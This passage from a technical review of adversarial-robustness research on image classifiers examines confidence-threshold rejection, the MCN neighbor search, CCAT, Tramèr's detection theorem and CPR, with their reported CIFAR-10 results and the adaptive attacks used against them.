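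| η = ξ | Base network correct | MCN correct | Right label among MCN's top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 99.44% |
| 0.015 | 94.8% | 95.8% | 98.94% |

The paper emphasizes the last column, which counts a success if the right label is one of the two most confident candidates. A system that has to give one answer has no sure way to pick between them, and its accuracy improves by only 0.7 or 1.0 percentage points. The paper also gives no top-two figure for the base network. That network's second choice may often have been right when its first was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the 99.44% is due to the search.

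Counting every target class separately also makes both systems look more robust than they are. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs only one of the nine attempts to succeed. At the same radius of 0.010, the rejection experiment found a wrong prediction for 11% of images, while 3.9% of attempts succeeded here.

In January, Wu and colleagues reported an "almost perfect success rate" on attacks that fooled the base network. By July, the correction rate was about a quarter. In the meantime, they had modified their attacks to produce confident mistakes because they worried that HCNN might mask gradients. This change probably explains much of the fall.

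Even these attacks were not fully adaptive, because they raised the base network's confidence in a wrong class without optimizing through the MCN search. They therefore did not target inputs that would make the search itself choose a wrong answer, and such inputs could well exist. If a confident wrong point lies 0.020 from the original image, an attacker limited to 0.010 can submit the image halfway to it. The base network may still classify that image correctly, but the wrong point is now within the search radius. MCN will choose it if it is more confident than every correct point in range. The rejection experiment found wrong predictions of confidence 0.9 or more within 0.020 for 14.7% of images, so an attacker would have some candidates to try.

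### Why confidence fails near a radius of 0.03

Wu and colleagues wrote that confidence "almost completely loses control" at a radius of 0.03, the distance for which the network had been trained. They attributed this to the size of the region. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.03 can craft a careful adversarial example, but can also add nearly random noise over the whole image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the region of radius 0.03 has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ times the volume of the region of radius 0.01.

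They saw two ways this could defeat adversarial training. Gradient steps may explore only a small part of the region, so training makes confidence reliable only there. Or the objective may be too strict, since no network should have to be right about a region full of noise.

A shortage of data is another plausible cause. The network in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* was robust on its training images, at least against the attack used, but not on test images. This is some evidence against the other two explanations, though a stronger attack might have found mistakes around the training images too.

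As a remedy, they proposed changing the training objective, but did not test this. The new objective would require correct predictions only in a small neighborhood of each image, with a radius of perhaps 0.01, and would encourage low confidence outside it. A defender could then start from an attacked image and move toward higher confidence until reaching a region where the network's answer could be trusted.

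## How later attacks and studies tested these ideas

No published attack seems to target HCNN or MCN by name. Later researchers tested the simpler defense from 2018, a confidence threshold, on similar adversarially trained networks. The only evidence on the search for a confident neighbor comes from attacks on comparable defenses, so conclusions about that search are less certain.

### Attacking a confidence threshold

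Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true class, which is the wrong goal against a confidence threshold. Suppose two altered images lie within the allowed radius. On the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and three wrong classes 0.33 each. On the second, it gives the true class 0.08 and a single wrong class 0.92. The first image ranks higher under PGD's objective because its cross-entropy loss is 4.6, against 2.5 for the second. But a threshold of 0.9 rejects the first image and accepts the second.

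The attacker should therefore look for the most confident wrong prediction, and one such search covers every threshold. If the most confident mistake near an image has confidence 0.93, the attack succeeds on that image only at thresholds up to 0.93. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, applies this idea to combining several attacks. The attacker keeps whichever of two adversarial examples the model misclassifies with more confidence and, if the threshold is known, spends more computing time on images whose mistakes are still below it.

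Wu and colleagues had already attacked their own threshold by maximizing confidence. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, made the search stronger. Their version of PGD discards any step that doesn't raise the confidence of the mistake, then tries a shorter one. They combined it with other attacks and many restarts, and kept the most confident mistake for each image. The threshold rejected at most 1% of the unaltered images that a network classified correctly. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 images that passed it:

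| Training | ℓ∞ change of 0.03 | ℓ∞ change of 0.06 | ℓ2 change of 2 | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, network from Mądry's group | 45.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| Adversarial, network from Stutz and colleagues | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 72.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated (CCAT) | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 0.0% |

The threshold alone did little for adversarially trained networks. In a separate comparison, it lowered one such network's error from 61.3% to 60.9%. Stutz and colleagues found that rejecting up to 5% of correct predictions helped only slightly more. These small gains agree with the weak 2018 results at a radius of 0.030.

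CCAT, their own method, is close to the remedy that Wu and colleagues had proposed but not tested: high confidence very near each image and low confidence further out. During training, the target for an attacked image gives the true class a weight of

λ = (1 − ‖Δ‖∞ / 0.03)¹⁰

and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, the target probability of the true class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 after a change of 0.003 and 0.10, no better than chance, after a change of 0.015.

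CCAT roughly halved the error under ℓ2 changes, which were not used in its training, but did worse than adversarial training at the radius for which both had trained. It was also harder to evaluate, because testing with a single attack understated its error by much more than it did for adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CCAT's error was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% under all the attacks together. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

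### Predicting the probability of the true class

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, measured how much a rejection rule could improve on a confidence threshold. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 53.6% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255. With a confidence threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, accuracy on the accepted images rose to 57.2%. That accuracy would have been 88.8% if the defender could instead threshold the probability of the true class.

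The defender doesn't know the true class, so the network learns to estimate the probability it assigns to that class. It does this with a second output, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the confidence. If the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat", the second output should be about 0.19, which lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.15. For a correct prediction, the second output should be 1.

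They proved that accurate estimates separate right predictions from wrong ones, provided that the confidence is already high enough. But accurate estimates are hard to learn. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy on accepted images was 57.3% with plain confidence and 58.2% with the new score. The new score also did better under five attacks designed to fool the classifier and the rejection rule together.

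They also showed that testing with an attack that ignores rejection can be misleading. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, the network classified only 48.6% of images correctly, but rejection appeared to raise accuracy to 84.3%. AutoAttack looks for any change of label, so the network presumably made many of its mistakes with low confidence, which made them easy to reject.

Better training has improved robustness more than these rejection rules have. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD. By 2021, according to Pang and colleagues, the best adversarially trained networks reached about 67% at a similar radius, using extra training data.

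### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to reject an adversarial example than to classify it correctly. He showed how to turn a detector that works against attacks of size ε into a classifier that works against attacks of size ε/2.

The classifier returns the detector's answer if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it looks for any accepted point within ε/2 and returns the detector's answer there. Suppose the detector is robust on the original image x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer there must be correct.

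This is very close to MCN with η and ξ both equal to δ/2, except that MCN chooses the most confident point rather than any accepted one. But the theorem assumes a perfect search, which is generally intractable for a neural network.

Tramèr therefore offers the result as a check on published claims, not as a practical defense. If a detector's claimed accuracy implies a classifier far better than any known, the claim is suspect even if that classifier would be slow, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such a classifier. For example, one detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of 1.45. The best classifier at that size reached 30%.

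The 2018 rejection results pass this check easily. At a radius of 0.020 and a threshold of 0.90, PGD found an accepted mistake for 14.7% of the images, so the detector was robust on at most 85.3%. By the theorem, such a detector implies a classifier that is robust at a radius of 0.010 on at most 85.3% of the images. The base network already resisted PGD at that radius on 89%.

The theorem also has a converse, which suggests that confidence was not the best signal. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labeled point within ε/2 of it. If the 89% is accurate, a perfect check of this kind with a radius of 0.010 would have been robust at 0.020 on 89% of the images, compared with at most 85.3% for the threshold. It would also have accepted at least 89% of the unaltered images, about the same as the threshold's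 90%.

### Counting rejections as failures

A rejection rule also gives an attacker a new target. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the confidence estimates useless for distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. The 2018 experiments did not count rejections forced by an attacker as failures.

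Jiefeng Chen, Wu and Jha returned to this problem five years later in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023). They argue that such rejections have a downside, since a person may have to step in. They count a rejection as a failure if the change to the image is small, and penalize rejections less as the change grows.

Their defense, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a practical version of the check in Tramèr's converse. For each input, it uses ten steps of PGD to look for a different label within a small radius, 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, and rejects the input if it finds one. Their two-class theorem explains why this can help. Suppose the attacker can change an image by up to 8/255 and the defense rejects everything within 2/255 of the decision boundary. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to go 2/255 past the boundary,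 so the original image must be within 6/255 of it. If rejecting an image changed by up to 4/255 also counts as a failure, an attacker who wants a rejection needs an original image within 4/255 + 2/255 = 6/255 of the boundary. Images between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary are therefore safe, although the attacker could change their labels without rejection in place.

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with confidence thresholds on CIFAR-10, letting each method reject about 5% of correctly classified natural images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. In the middle column, rejecting a change of up to 0.4/255 also counts as a failure:

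| Defense | Failures at 8/255 | At 8/255, counting small rejections | Failures at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 91.2% |

At 8/255, CPR failed on about 7 percentage points fewer images than a threshold did, a clear improvement, but it still failed on more than four in ten. Its advantage shrinks if rejections of larger changes also count as failures. CCAT failed on every image once rejections of small changes counted, even though a change of 0.4/255 is too small for an ordinary image file to record. This is a serious problem for the 2018 proposal to confine confidence to a small region, because an attacker can push almost any image out of a region that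 is too small.

Attacks on CCAT had also improved. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 7.4%, but Chen and colleagues found failures on 16.8% of images.

### Repairing an input before classifying it

Defenses that try to repair an input before classifying it have a poor record. An attacker wants the gradient of the whole defended system, but the repair step may not have a usable one. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the repair normally, then computing the gradient as if the repair had left the image unchanged. This approximation often works because a repair usually returns an image close to its input. They used it to reduce the accuracy of PixelDefend, which moves images toward ones that are likely under a generative model, to 9% on CIFAR-10.

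*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) shows that two defenses fail under attack. Both remove noise from an image before it is classified. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The other defense removes the noise with a trained network, so an attacker can run PGD through that network and the classifier together.

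By 2020, most researchers knew to test defenses with adaptive attacks, but many still did it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen recently published defenses whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so withstanding one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defense works.

The closest evidence on MCN comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which studied defenses that, like MCN, run an optimization for each input. None was significantly more robust than defenses without this step, and some weakened the underlying network and took longer to classify each image. In 2021, Jiefeng Chen, Wu, Jha and two colleagues had reached a similar result for defenses that retrain a network on the test inputs. Their attacks broke several of these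 defenses that had resisted earlier attacks.

The 2018 tests of MCN did not attack its search, but later attacks on CPR show how one could do so. Chen and colleagues looked for an image on which the same wrong class had a high probability both at the submitted image and at the point the defender's PGD search returned. They used the approximation from Athalye and colleagues to get past the search. Against MCN, an attacker could raise the wrong class's probability at the point the search returns.

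That attack would take a lot of computation. MCN needed 5,000 gradient computations to classify one image, so an attack with 100 steps would need about 500,000 for each target class. This would slow an attacker down, but it would also make it hard for the defender to test MCN thoroughly. MCN's small gain in accuracy came against attacks that ignored the search, and it would probably not survive an attack that took the search into account.

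### Defenses that model the manifold

Other researchers used the manifold assumption more directly, by training a generative model to learn what natural images look like. MagNet, a 2017 defense, used networks that compress and reconstruct images. It rejected inputs that the networks reconstructed badly and moved the others toward their reconstructions. Carlini and Wagner broke it in November 2017, the month Wu and colleagues first posted their paper. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to gaps between MagNet's model of natural images and its classifier. They considered confidence an easier signal to use, because they could separate right predictions from wrong ones without first deciding which images are natural.

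Even a perfect model of the manifold would not necessarily prevent adversarial examples. Defense-GAN replaces an input with the nearest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The real version's imperfect search altered many of these examples, so their attack on the full system succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST.

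Jang and Somesh Jha, with Susmit Jha, identified a more basic obstacle in 2020. A typical generator is a continuous function that turns random points from a single connected cloud into images. A continuous function can't split a connected set into separate pieces. If cats and dogs lie on two separate manifolds, the generator must either miss part of one or produce images in the gap between them. In the second case, the defense treats images in the gap as natural and may move an attacked image there. A generator therefore needs to reflect the number of separate pieces in the data, for example by drawing its random points from several separate clouds.

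Confidence avoids this obstacle, since a continuous function can be high on two separate manifolds and low between them. But training doesn't reliably produce such a function. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that many common networks assign almost full confidence to their predictions far from the data. These networks are piecewise linear, so along a straight line leading away from the data, each logit eventually changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others then grows without limit, and the probability of its class approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so this proof doesn't directly cover valid images.

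In their noise tests, Stutz and colleagues started with random pixels and changed each value by up to 0.03 to raise the network's confidence. The adversarially trained networks in the table above accepted 72.5% and 78.5% of the resulting images. CCAT accepted none, as an ideal classifier should under the manifold assumption, but it made more mistakes than either of them on photographs changed by up to 0.03.
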